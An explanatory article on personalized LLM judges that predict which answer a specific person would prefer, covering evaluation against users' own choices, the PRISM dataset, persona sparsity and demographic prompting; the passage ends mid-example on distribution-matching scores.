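# Personalized LLM judges: predicting which answer a particular person would prefer

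## What a personalized judge does and how it is checked

A personalized judge is a large language model that predicts which of two answers a particular person would prefer. It bases its prediction on information about that person, such as their age and country, a paragraph they wrote about their values, or answers they picked earlier. Researchers use these judges when asking the person would take too long or cost too much. Usually they want to know whether an assistant that adapts to its users gives them answers they like better. Some researchers also train assistants on the judge's predictions.

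A personalized judge extends an ordinary language-model judge, which scores an answer, or picks the better of two, with no particular reader in mind. Ordinary judges do work that paid annotators used to do, and *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the switch: model judges scale easily, stay consistent and cost little. Because they tend to favor whichever answer comes first, that study put the answers in random order. It also asked for answers of similar length in case the judge favored long ones. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, cite earlier work in which ordinary judges agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time on ordinary material.

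LLM judges are usually checked for agreement with a pool of annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) points out that most work of this kind relies on pooled preferences, so the judge reproduces the crowd's consensus rather than any particular person's view. That hardly matters for a question about the boiling point of water, but it matters when people want different kinds of answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, and the crowd's average opinion can't show which one this user wants.

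### The set-up

A personalized judge receives a user profile in addition to what an ordinary judge receives. Dong and colleagues' prompt puts the profile before the question and the two answers, and tells the model to select the answer "that the user would most likely prefer." The model replies with a letter in double square brackets, which a program extracts. If the model refuses or gets the format wrong, the program asks again, up to four times. The researchers then compare the letter with the real user's choice.

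*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each case as (x, y₁, y₂, u), where x is the question, y₁ is the answer the user preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and u is information about the user. A personalized judge takes x, u and the two answers and picks one of the answers. A user-blind judge is the same model without u. Because y₁ is always the preferred answer, the tester has to shuffle the two answers before giving them to the judge. Otherwise, a judge that always picks the first answer would get a perfect score.

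The contents of u vary. A persona is a text that describes the person's traits, values, occupation or stated wishes. A persona that consists only of group attributes such as age, gender, race and education is a demographic profile. A preference history is a record of the person's earlier choices, ratings or writing. These types can overlap. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software condenses a person's listening history into a short written profile, which the judge reads.

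That podcast study used a personalized judge to evaluate two recommendation models for 47 participants, and compared the judge's verdicts on each participant's recommendations with that participant's own feedback. If they match well enough, the next pair of models can be evaluated without listeners. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) uses the same kind of judge for routing, the task of sending each user's questions to the most suitable of several language models. The judge reads a user profile and picks the best answer from those of all the candidate models.

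A more ambitious use of a personalized judge is to help train an assistant. Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, which scores answers so that the assistant can learn to produce high-scoring ones. He and colleagues suggest that a judge of individuals could support a reward model for each person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) already uses a judge in place of people, with simulated students as the users. The judge estimates how likely a student is to prefer one answer to another, the researchers draw artificial clicks from those probabilities, and the system uses the clicks to personalize its answers. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation, because the assistant learns to satisfy preferences that the person does not have.

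### Whose verdict counts

Dong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human judgment. A first-person judgment comes from the person for whom the assistant tailors its answers. A third-person judgment is someone else's guess at that person's judgment, usually based on a written description of them. A personalized judge's output is also a third-person judgment, made by a machine.

Some papers check their judge without asking the users themselves. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests assistants that store facts about their users, with a judge that grades how badly an answer's errors spoil the user's experience. Two recruited annotators graded the same answers under the same guidelines. The judge's agreement with them was 0.87 (1 is a perfect match) on quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and penalizes large gaps between grades more heavily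 than small ones. This is good evidence that the judge applies the guidelines as a careful outsider would, but it doesn't show whether users would agree with the grades, because they had no part in the check. The check in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) is even further removed from users, because other language models voted on whether the judge had followed its instructions.

Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In the study of simulated students, two different language models favored the same answer in 80.7% of the comparisons where neither was indifferent. The study's two human authors agreed on only 69.6% of the comparisons they both labeled. The models' higher agreement may mean they are reliable, but it may also come from shared assumptions about what "a student like this" wants, and it would be just as high if those assumptions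 were false.

The argument for checking a judge against the person's own choices is that they are the only direct observation of what that person prefers. When Dong and colleagues hired outsiders to guess a person's preferences from a profile, the outsiders were often wrong. People can choose carelessly, or choose differently a week later, which limits how accurate any judge can be. Still, of these checks, only comparison with the person's own choices can show that a judge has misunderstood the person.

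### Agreement, chance and the user-blind judge

Agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the first-person judgment. If a judge matches the users' choices on 650 of 1,000 pairs, agreement is 65%. A judge that guesses at random between two answers agrees 50% of the time on average. Some tests add a third option for a tie or a neutral verdict, which lowers the figure for random guessing to 33%. He and colleagues use the three-way form because they regard "neutral" as a genuine opinion that a forced choice would hide. Figures from the two forms are not comparable, since 60% is a much better result with three options than with two.

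An agreement rate of 70% on a two-way choice is 20 points above chance, but it may reflect no knowledge of any user. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. Four judges predict each person's choice.

| Judge (all figures invented) | Right about the 70 who prefer A | Right about the 30 who prefer B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, on average | 35 | 15 | 50% |
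| User-blind judge that always picks A | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Personalized judge, first version | 64 | 14 | 78% |
| Personalized judge, second version | 52 | 18 | 70% |

The user-blind judge has no information about the person. It reaches 70% accuracy by picking A, which is more popular, perhaps because it is clearer or better informed. The first personalized judge reaches 78%. The 8 extra points come from the personal information, and the other 20 points above chance come from information about the answers.

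The second personalized judge picks up some differences between people, since it predicts B for 18 of the 30 who want B but only 18 of the 70 who want A. Compared with the user-blind judge, it gets 18 more predictions right among the minority and 18 more wrong among the majority, so it is no better overall. A test that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss a judge that serves unusual users well.

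If a share p of people prefer one answer of a pair, a user-blind judge can be right about at most max(p, 1 − p) of them, the share who prefer the more popular answer. Over a set of pairs, its highest possible agreement is the average of these shares. For three pairs on which people split 90–10, 70–30 and 50–50, that average is 70%. The maximum therefore depends on which pairs are in the test set. A set full of lopsided pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one, will make every judge look well informed about its users.

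In practice a user-blind judge is rarely this good, because it has to predict from the text which answer most people like. For a fair comparison, it should match the personalized judge in everything except u. He and colleagues do this with their Base Judge, which uses the same model and two-step procedure but gets no persona and no examples of the person's earlier verdicts. The comparison is needed because a persona can add little. In Dong and colleagues' first results on real users' ratings, agreement was 72.8% with a persona in the prompt and 68.5% without one.

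### The PRISM dataset

Those ratings came from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) for studying how different people judge chatbots. Testing a personalized judge requires people's own judgments and information about those people, and few datasets include both. As far as its creators knew, PRISM was the first to link ratings of model answers to detailed survey responses from the raters.

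Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries. The researchers drew samples of 300 for the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They ran 33 separate country studies elsewhere so that no single region would dominate. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

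Each participant first completed a survey about their demographics and experience with language models. The survey included two free-text questions useful for building a persona. One asked participants to describe their values and guiding principles in life, and the other asked them to write instructions for how an AI model should always behave. Participants also rated on a slider how important they found qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity or safety. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer.

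Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Participants typed an opening question and saw up to four answers, from models the system picked at random from a set of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The system recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Only the highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and at every later turn participants rated two answers from it. PRISM holds 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

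A judge that chooses between two answers needs pairs, but PRISM contains a separate score for each answer. Four rated answers to one question make six pairs, and the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the higher score. Very small differences probably mean nothing, so researchers count a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than a set threshold. Kirk and colleagues recommend a threshold between 5 and 10 points, based partly on ratings from participants who scored identical answers twice.

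The threshold for ties affects how hard the test is. If four answers score 82, 74, 40 and 38, a threshold of 10 makes 82–74 and 40–38 ties. The four remaining pairs each compare a good answer with a poor one. A threshold of 5 brings back 82–74, the hardest of the usable pairs. A higher threshold removes noise, but it also removes close pairs where knowing the person might have helped the judge.

Dong and colleagues used a threshold of 10, at the strict end of the range. They kept only opening turns, where the answers come from different models, and worked from the first 1,000 samples. They dropped every answer written by the model acting as judge, since models tend to favor their own text. They also dropped every refusal, since people mostly dislike refusals regardless of their individual preferences.

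One participant's 60 may be another's 80, so raw scores are hard to compare across people. A pair avoids this problem because it only compares two scores from the same person on the same occasion, but it doesn't record how strongly the person felt.

### What the design of PRISM leaves open

Kirk and colleagues had PRISM participants write their own questions because this resembles real use and because they wanted to see what different people ask. As a result, two participants rarely judged the same pair of answers. Even when two typed the same question, each saw answers from four of 21 models. If the models were drawn uniformly, the two participants would share at least one pair of models only about one time in seven, and even then the answers could differ, because a model's wording can change from one run to the next.

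The first consequence is that researchers cannot work out from PRISM's ratings how well a perfect user-blind judge would do. In the invented example, 100 people saw A and B, so we could say that 70 of them preferred A, but nearly every pair in PRISM was seen by only one person. Researchers therefore have to use a language model without a persona as the baseline, and that model may be a poor judge of what most people like. If a personalized judge beats it, we still don't know whether it would beat a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer.

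The second consequence is that differences between people get mixed up with differences between the questions they ask. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 happens to know little about the subject. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4, when their low ratings came from the topic. In the actual data, women and non-binary participants raised gender issues more often than men did, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. But on average, regressions on demographics and conversation type explained only about 3% of the variation in who raised a given topic.

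A person's question may indicate preferences that their demographics don't. In their 2026 study, Kirk and colleagues remark that the questions people ask loosely sort them by preference, so a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings can still learn tastes that go with certain kinds of question. A user-blind judge also reads the question, so if someone asks about prayer, it has some information about them even without a profile. The user-blind figure on PRISM may therefore already include a little personalization.

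Kirk and colleagues looked for clusters of PRISM participants who had asked practically the same thing. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Differences between people persisted when the question was held constant, so PRISM contains real personal disagreement, though it is hard to isolate.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that people can only reveal a preference between the answers they are shown. They asked 21 models a separate set of everyday questions. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed an emphasis on economic and physical security. Models they trained with standard methods on PRISM's original answers struggled to learn preferences along these lines, which are among the main ways values differ around the world. These experiments trained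 assistants and did not test judges, but they bear fairly directly on judges, because knowing a user's outlook doesn't help to choose between two answers that express the same outlook.

The answers often differ in quality. Dong and colleagues think that in many PRISM pairs one answer is clearly better regardless of the persona. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to lists, and lower scores to refusals, but such surface features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

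Zhang and colleagues then collected their own dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. To get answers that really differ, they prompted a single model to write four at once that represent diverse values. For more than 2,500 of the questions, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. These judgments show roughly how opinion divides on each set, so they can provide a user-blind baseline that comes from people instead of another model.

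## Judging from a written description of the person

The simplest way to tell a judge about someone is to describe them in a few lines. Before 2024, researchers who did this rarely checked the results. MT-Bench, a well-known test of ordinary judges, included some role-playing, but only with personas as simple as "imagine you are a doctor." Dong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether a judge can predict a real person's answers from a description of that person. They posted a preprint in June 2024 and published a revised version that November. The main results are the same in both, but one experiment changed substantially.

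### The judges and the descriptions

Dong and colleagues prompted each model to choose an answer and give a certainty score from 1 to 100. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Cohere's Command R+. Their tables label GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version, as "GPT-4". All four models are now old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the design still shows what such a test can and can't establish.

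The descriptions were short. For PRISM, they listed age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment status, education, marital status and religion, but left out what participants wrote about their values and about how an AI model should behave. The PRISM test therefore measured how well a judge can do with a demographic profile, not with written descriptions in general.

### What the four datasets ask

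Only PRISM asks the judge to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. The other three datasets substitute a related task.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA in 2023 from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel surveys. It contains 1,498 questions on 15 topics, with the respondents' answers and demographics. Dong and colleagues picked one two-option question at random from each topic and 200 respondents for each question, which makes about 3,000 cases but only 15 different questions. The judge reads a respondent's profile, which here includes political party, ideology and income, and guesses which option that respondent chose. Neither option is better written or better informed, so answer quality doesn't help the judge.

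Empathetic Conversations contains 1,000 short essays that people wrote in reaction to news articles, along with the writers' demographics and their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The judge gets two essays about the same article and must pick the one the described person wrote. Dong and colleagues ran about 500 of these cases.

Personal Reddit consists of 500 samples of Reddit posts, labeled with facts about their writers such as location, income and sex. Its creators wanted to test whether language models can infer such facts from what people write. For instance, a reader can estimate someone's age from a post about watching *Twin Peaks* after school, because the series aired in 1990 and 1991. No two users in the dataset answered the same question, so Dong and colleagues paired each user's reply with a reply to a different question by the user with the most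 similar profile. The judge decides which reply the described user wrote.

### How often the judges were right

Random guessing would score 50% on every row of this table.

| Dataset | What the judge has to pick | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The answer the user rated higher | 72.2% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| OpinionQA | The survey option the respondent chose | 62.9% | 56.9% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
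| Empathetic Conversations | The essay the person wrote | 50.7% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 54.1% |
| Personal Reddit | The reply the person wrote | 94.9% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

Dong and colleagues doubt that the high scores on Personal Reddit reflect personalization. They imagine a profile that includes "I enjoy outdoor activities," with one reply that reads "I love hiking" and another that reads "I prefer watching movies indoors." A judge can solve this by checking which reply fits the description, much as it would check whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset makes this easy because its posts reveal facts about the people who wrote them. A chatbot's answer usually reveals nothing about the person reading it, so a judge of preferences has to work out how someone with the described traits would react to a text by somebody else. A high score on Personal Reddit doesn't show that a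 model can make this harder inference.

Dong and colleagues report an average of 72.5% for GPT-4 across the four datasets and describe their judges as around 70% accurate. Without Personal Reddit, GPT-4's average falls to 65.1%.

On Empathetic Conversations, the three weaker models scored so close to 50% that, with about 500 cases, their results are hard to tell from guessing. Dong and colleagues suspect that the essays are too alike, because the articles are mostly grim, chosen to provoke empathy, and different people respond to them in similar ways.

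GPT-4 also lost most of its lead on PRISM, the one dataset of real preferences. It finished less than a point ahead of Llama 3 and Command R+, which is well within sampling error for a test of about 1,000 pairs.

### What the description added

Dong and colleagues' user-blind judge scored 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathetic Conversations. A score near 50% is expected on Empathetic Conversations, because nothing in the pair of essays indicates which author the tester has in mind. Adding the description raised the scores by 4.3 points on PRISM, 6.0 on OpinionQA and 9.3 on Empathetic Conversations.

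These gains may be overstated. The table's caption attributes all the results to Command R+, but the figures with a persona are identical to GPT-4's. If the figures without a persona are Command R+'s, they should be compared with Command R+'s own scores with a persona, which reduces the gains to 3.5, 4.1 and 4.3 points. The published version has the same table and caption, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

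Two hundred people answered each of the 15 OpinionQA questions, so Dong and colleagues could have made a stricter comparison, with a judge that always picks the more popular option. They don't report this comparison. If opinion split 64 to 36 on average, that judge would beat GPT-4 given the full profile.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict survey answers. It argues against using the most popular answer as a baseline, because finding that answer requires the human data that the simulated respondents are supposed to replace. The paper instead compares each model with its user-blind version. That is the right comparison for someone who has no human data and wants to know whether a persona is worth adding. As with PRISM, though, beating the user-blind version doesn't show that a judge understands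 individuals.

### Letting the judge declare a tie

In a separate run, Dong and colleagues offered the judge a third option, a tie, and added the tied pairs they had left out before. On PRISM, where chance was now 33%, GPT-4 scored 72.7%, Command R+ 68.9%, Llama 3 67.8% and GPT-3.5 53.7%. On Empathetic Conversations, no model scored above 43.0%.

Their explanation is that models rarely declare a tie even when they can. The PRISM figures don't fit this very well. About a fifth of the PRISM pairs in this run were ties, so a judge that never declares one can't score above about 80%. To reach 72.7%, such a judge would have to be right on 91% of the other pairs, but GPT-4 was right on only 72.8% of them in the two-way test. Either GPT-4 declared ties fairly often on PRISM, or the share of ties was smaller than stated.

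The explanation works better for Empathetic Conversations, but its ties are oddly defined. Dong and colleagues counted two essays as tied if their writers had nearly the same empathy or distress score. The person still wrote one of the two essays, so a judge that correctly identifies it is marked wrong.

They conclude that a tie option is not ideal in practice and prefer the certainty score, because a tester can move the threshold to set aside more or fewer cases. Where people really are indifferent, the case made by He and colleagues for a neutral option is stronger. A tie means that the person has no preference, while low certainty means that the judge can't tell what the preference is. A judge may be highly certain that someone is indifferent, or very uncertain about what someone with a strong preference would choose.

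### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues blame much of the error on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the description doesn't bear on the question. For example, a description that says only that someone is a doctor gives a judge almost no basis for predicting what they like to drink. Earlier papers used the same term for a shortage of conversations in which speakers reveal their traits. In the new sense, sparsity depends on the question as well as the description. The one-word description "vegetarian" helps a lot in predicting someone's preferences about restaurants but is almost no help with tax policy.

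The problem is hard to fix by collecting more facts about the person. Nobody knows in advance which facts will be relevant to a future question, and long surveys are expensive and produce incomplete data.

Later work supports the idea that most facts about a person are usually irrelevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators reviewed 3,973 pairings of a user's attribute with a prompt and marked the attribute as relevant about 20% of the time. Language-model judges did so 40 to 60% of the time. The annotators were not the users themselves, who might have judged differently, but a gap this wide suggests that models treat as relevant some facts that most people would ignore. A sparse description is therefore worse for a personalized judge than an empty one if an irrelevant fact sways the verdict.

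Models also fail when they have the relevant information. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice when an answer makes poor use of information about the user. When an answer used too little of it, both human annotators caught the error in 94.4% of cases, while Kimi K2.5, the strongest model reported, caught it in 63.9%. Kimi also wrongly flagged 26% of the sound answers. The comparison rests on only 36 such errors, so the exact figures could change considerably. But a lack of information can't explain Kimi's misses, because the annotators had the same material and caught nearly all the errors.

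### Taking parts of the description away

To test their explanation, Dong and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the input to see what each contributed. In the preprint, the judge received either the full profile, three features they considered important (education, location and ethnicity), or only religion, which they considered the least important. In the published version, they dropped the religion test and tested location, ethnicity and education one at a time.

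Both versions report high-certainty and low-certainty cases separately. The table below pools the counts for GPT-4 to give its overall agreement.

| What the judge was told | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 72.7% | 63.4% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Religion only (preprint) | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| Location only (published version) | 59% | 58% |
| Ethnicity only (published version) | 61% | 58% |
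| Education only (published version) | 60% | 58% |
| Nothing (possibly Command R+) | 68.5% | 57.5% |

The single-feature rows in the published version are approximate, because some printed accuracies don't match the counts beside them. For ethnicity on OpinionQA, the printed accuracy is 69.8%, but the count beside it is 1,728 correct out of 3,000, which is 57.6%.

On OpinionQA, describing the person with one feature barely improved the judge's results over giving no description. Three features improved them by about four points and the full profile by about six, so the judge does use the description, but it helps only a little. Party and ideology are among the features that only the full profile includes. Together, all the features beyond those three added about two points, a small gain given that one might expect party and ideology to matter a lot in a survey of opinions.

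On PRISM, GPT-4's accuracy in the preprint hardly changed with the number of facts it had about a person. It did as well knowing only the person's religion as knowing all nine facts, and slightly worse with three facts than with one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of PRISM's answers. If they are right, a judge that scores 73% on PRISM beats chance almost entirely by judging the answers themselves, and gains a few points at most from knowing the user.

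The published figures for single features seem to contradict this. GPT-4's accuracy drops to about 60% with one feature, so the full profile appears to add 12 points. But a judge with no description scores 68.5%. Taken at face value, these results mean that GPT-4 predicts a person's choices worse when it knows their level of education than when it knows nothing about them. A single fact could mislead a judge in this way, but religion alone did not have this effect in the preprint. Command R+ scores even lower, at 51 to 53%, on a dataset where recognizing the better answer should be enough to score clearly above chance.

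These runs also cover fewer cases, between 818 and 914, compared with about 1,000 in the earlier ones. Something besides the description probably changed, and the paper doesn't explain what. Its appendix still contains the old sentence that on PRISM the preference "can be inferred regardless of the persona." The preprint's PRISM figures are safer to rely on because they fit better with the rest of the evidence, although the published version would normally take precedence.

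*APM* (2026) found that newer models also confuse quality with personalization. It had gpt-oss-120b score how well answers to 100 prompts were personalized. The answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, neither of which had any information about the users. The larger model's answers still scored 16 to 30% higher, so a judge can give an assistant a higher personalization score just because it writes better.

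### Would a fuller description help?

Dong and colleagues recommend addressing sparse descriptions with personas that are "as fine-grained as possible," but later evidence on richer descriptions is discouraging.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) simulated survey respondents, each modeled on a real person, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Accuracy was 0.748 with a full persona drawn from rich data about the individual and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answering scored 0.629, and the full persona was only modestly better than an empty one. These are survey answers, as in OpinionQA, so the result may not carry over to chatbot answers. Still, it suggests that extending a description beyond the first dozen or so facts can fail to improve accuracy.

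*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) went further and gave its judges the same context that the users had. The users were trying out a personalized system for deep research, which searches for sources and writes a long report. Four judges predicted whether the user liked or disliked a given output. They saw material such as the papers involved and the passages the user had highlighted, along with six worked examples and a definition of each aspect they had to assess. None of the four did better than a baseline that always gives the more common verdict.

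That test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge could be right two-thirds of the time by always predicting that the user was satisfied. A developer who relied on such a judge would learn nothing about what had gone wrong. The paper acknowledges that extensive engineering might produce a better judge, but it recommends asking users.

Neither study repeats Dong and colleagues' experiment, and both involve different tasks. In both, the judges had far more information than nine demographic facts and still gained little from it, so a longer description does not by itself fix sparsity. Another remedy is to build the description from the person's own behavior. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this by writing a persona from a user's past interactions.

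### People guessing from the same description

To find out whether people could do better than the judge's 63% accuracy with so little information, Dong and colleagues gave them the same task. They recruited 30 Americans through Prolific, balanced by gender and political affiliation, each with at least 50 earlier tasks and a 99% approval rating. Three of them judged each of 300 cases from OpinionQA, following the same instructions as the models, and the majority decided the verdict.

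The crowd workers' majority vote was right on 190 of the 300 cases (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right on 187 (62.3%). The sampling error on 300 cases is almost three points, so the two results are indistinguishable. When Dong and colleagues counted each worker's guess separately, the workers' accuracy fell to 59.6%, against 62.4% for GPT-4 on the same cases.

Researchers who build conversational systems often treat outsiders' guesses of this kind as the gold standard, so the low human score matters at least as much as the comparison. The outsiders also didn't agree much with one another, as two annotators gave the same verdict only 59.7% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues call this "a reasonably high level of internal consistency," but with two options, people answering at random would agree half the time.

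The result fits the idea of persona sparsity. GPT-4 and the crowd workers reached about the same accuracy from the same descriptions, as one would expect if the descriptions were the limit. This doesn't prove persona sparsity, because people and models may use a profile poorly for the same reasons, such as relying on the same stereotypes. A better test would fit a statistical model to many other respondents' answers and measure how well the same ten facts predict the answers of people it hasn't seen. If that model also stopped near 63%, the case for sparsity would be much stronger, whereas 75% would show that the descriptions contain useful information that both GPT-4 and the crowd workers missed.

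Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on emotions in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They asked people to label the emotions in texts they had written, then had outsiders and language models label the same texts. Both fell well short of matching the writers' labels, but the models did better than the outsiders in nearly every comparison. This is a stronger result for the models than the draw on OpinionQA, perhaps because a text reveals more about its writer's feelings than a profile does about a person's opinions. Outsiders did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Telling the models the writer's demographics also improved their labels, by a small but statistically significant margin.

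## Demographic profiles: which groups they help and which they hurt

Datasets that include information about their raters usually record age, gender, race and education. Researchers who want a judge to rate texts as those people would can put these facts in the prompt, which is called sociodemographic prompting. Typically, the researcher tells the model that it is White and 35 to 39 years old, shows it a Reddit comment and asks how offensive the comment is on a five-point scale. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 papers and found that they differ in how they assign the role to the model and in which words they use to signal the demographics.

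The method can fail for two reasons. Age, gender, race and education may be weak predictors of how a person will rate a text, which would limit any judge, human or machine. Or they may be good predictors that the model uses badly. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of single texts rather than choices between two chatbot answers, though both tasks require the same kind of guess about a reader.

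### How much the attributes explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) ran regressions on ten datasets in which several people had rated each text. They allowed each text its own average rating and measured the share of the total variation in ratings that known facts about the raters explained. For comparison, they did the same with votes in the 2012 US presidential election. The table shows some of the results.

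| What people judged | What the researchers knew about them | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 10.6% |
| Whom to vote for as president | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 71.9% |

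The figures for the ten datasets ranged from 0.5% to the 10.6% in the table. Part of the variation in ratings comes from the texts, since nearly everyone finds some comments more offensive than others. For a personalized judge, the relevant question is how well the attributes explain differences between people who rate the same text. Hu and Collier's figures imply that they explain about 4% of those differences for offensiveness and 2.5% for politeness.

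These shares could be too low, because the regression adds up the effect of each attribute separately and misses opinions that only a combined group, such as young women, holds. Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for that reason. But the true share for politeness would have to be many times higher before a judge could learn much about one person from a demographic profile.

They then tested whether models use profiles when the profiles are informative, by prompting models with the profiles of 600 respondents on 21 questions from the election survey. The better the profile predicted the real answers, the better the models did. One of the strongest, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. On questions where the profile explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured almost nothing. All these models date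 from 2023, so the 81% is out of date, but the low ceiling on predicting ratings of texts applies to any model, because profiles explain little of how people rate them.

Hu and Collier prompted six models to predict individual ratings of texts. On the three datasets with a five-point scale, adding the rater's demographic profile reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points. But the share of variation in people's ratings that the predictions explained barely changed on two of these datasets, and it rose on the third mainly because of one model, the untuned Llama 2. Shifting every prediction by the same amount changes the average error but not the explained variation, so the profile seems mostly to have moved the models' ratings to a better overall level, without helping them tell one rater from another.

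### What a trained model learns from a profile

Prompting might be a poor way to draw out what a model could learn about demographic groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. They combined five datasets, which cover the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of texts and contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators.

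One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an ID number for the annotator, and a fourth received the text, the demographics and the ID number. The ID number itself contains no information about the annotator, but during training the model can use it to link all of that person's ratings.

In the first test, the model predicted how annotators from the training data would rate new texts. The demographic attributes improved the predictions on every task, but the identifying number improved them far more, and using both was no better than using the number alone. In the second test, the annotators were new to the model, and the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate emails, for example, it should have predicted the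 ratings of new older women better.

To find out what the model had learned, Orlikowski and colleagues split the annotators from the first test into two groups. One group had profiles that many others shared, such as the 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree in the offensiveness data. The other had profiles that nobody else had, such as the one Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree. The gains came mostly from people with unique profiles, while people with common ones gained little or nothing. The model was using a unique profile to identify the person and draw on their other ratings.

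For offensiveness, the model trained on only 183 annotators, which may be too few to learn anything about groups. For sentiment, it trained on 1,036 and still gained almost nothing, although that dataset recruited only people over 50. However, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein reported in 2023 that demographic attributes predicted individual ratings better than identifying numbers did. Orlikowski and colleagues mention this conflict and suggest that features of the datasets or the models may explain it.

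### Comparing a judge with a whole group

A judge that can't predict an individual's ratings might still predict how a group's ratings are spread. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on three of the tasks Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled: rating how intimate a tweet is, how offensive a Reddit comment is and how polite a workplace email is. After filtering, the data contained 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators, about six per text.

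They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Twenty-two of them formed eleven pairs, each with a base model that was trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version that was trained further to follow requests. The other, Qwen 3 32B, was instruction-tuned only. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the five options, and compared these probabilities with the shares of the group's annotators who chose each option.

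One comment in the data shows why they compare whole distributions. Four men and four women rated it. Two men chose the second option on the scale and two chose the third. Two women chose "not offensive at all," one chose the middle option and one chose "very offensive." Both groups have the same average rating, so a test based on averages would not detect the difference between them.

To measure the distance between two distributions, the researchers use the earth mover's distance (EMD). It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If Pₖ is the judge's total probability for the first k options and Qₖ is the group's total share for the same options, then with K options

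EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, where the sum runs up to option K − 1,

and the similarity score is

s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1).

The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when all the judge's probability is at one end of the scale and all the people's ratings are at the other. The effect of a profile, Δs, is the score with the profile minus the score without it, with both scores measured against the same group's ratings.

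The table shows this calculation for the four men and Llama 3.1 70B. Columns A to E run from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive," and each cell gives the running total up to that option.

| Running total | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model without a profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model told it is a man | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

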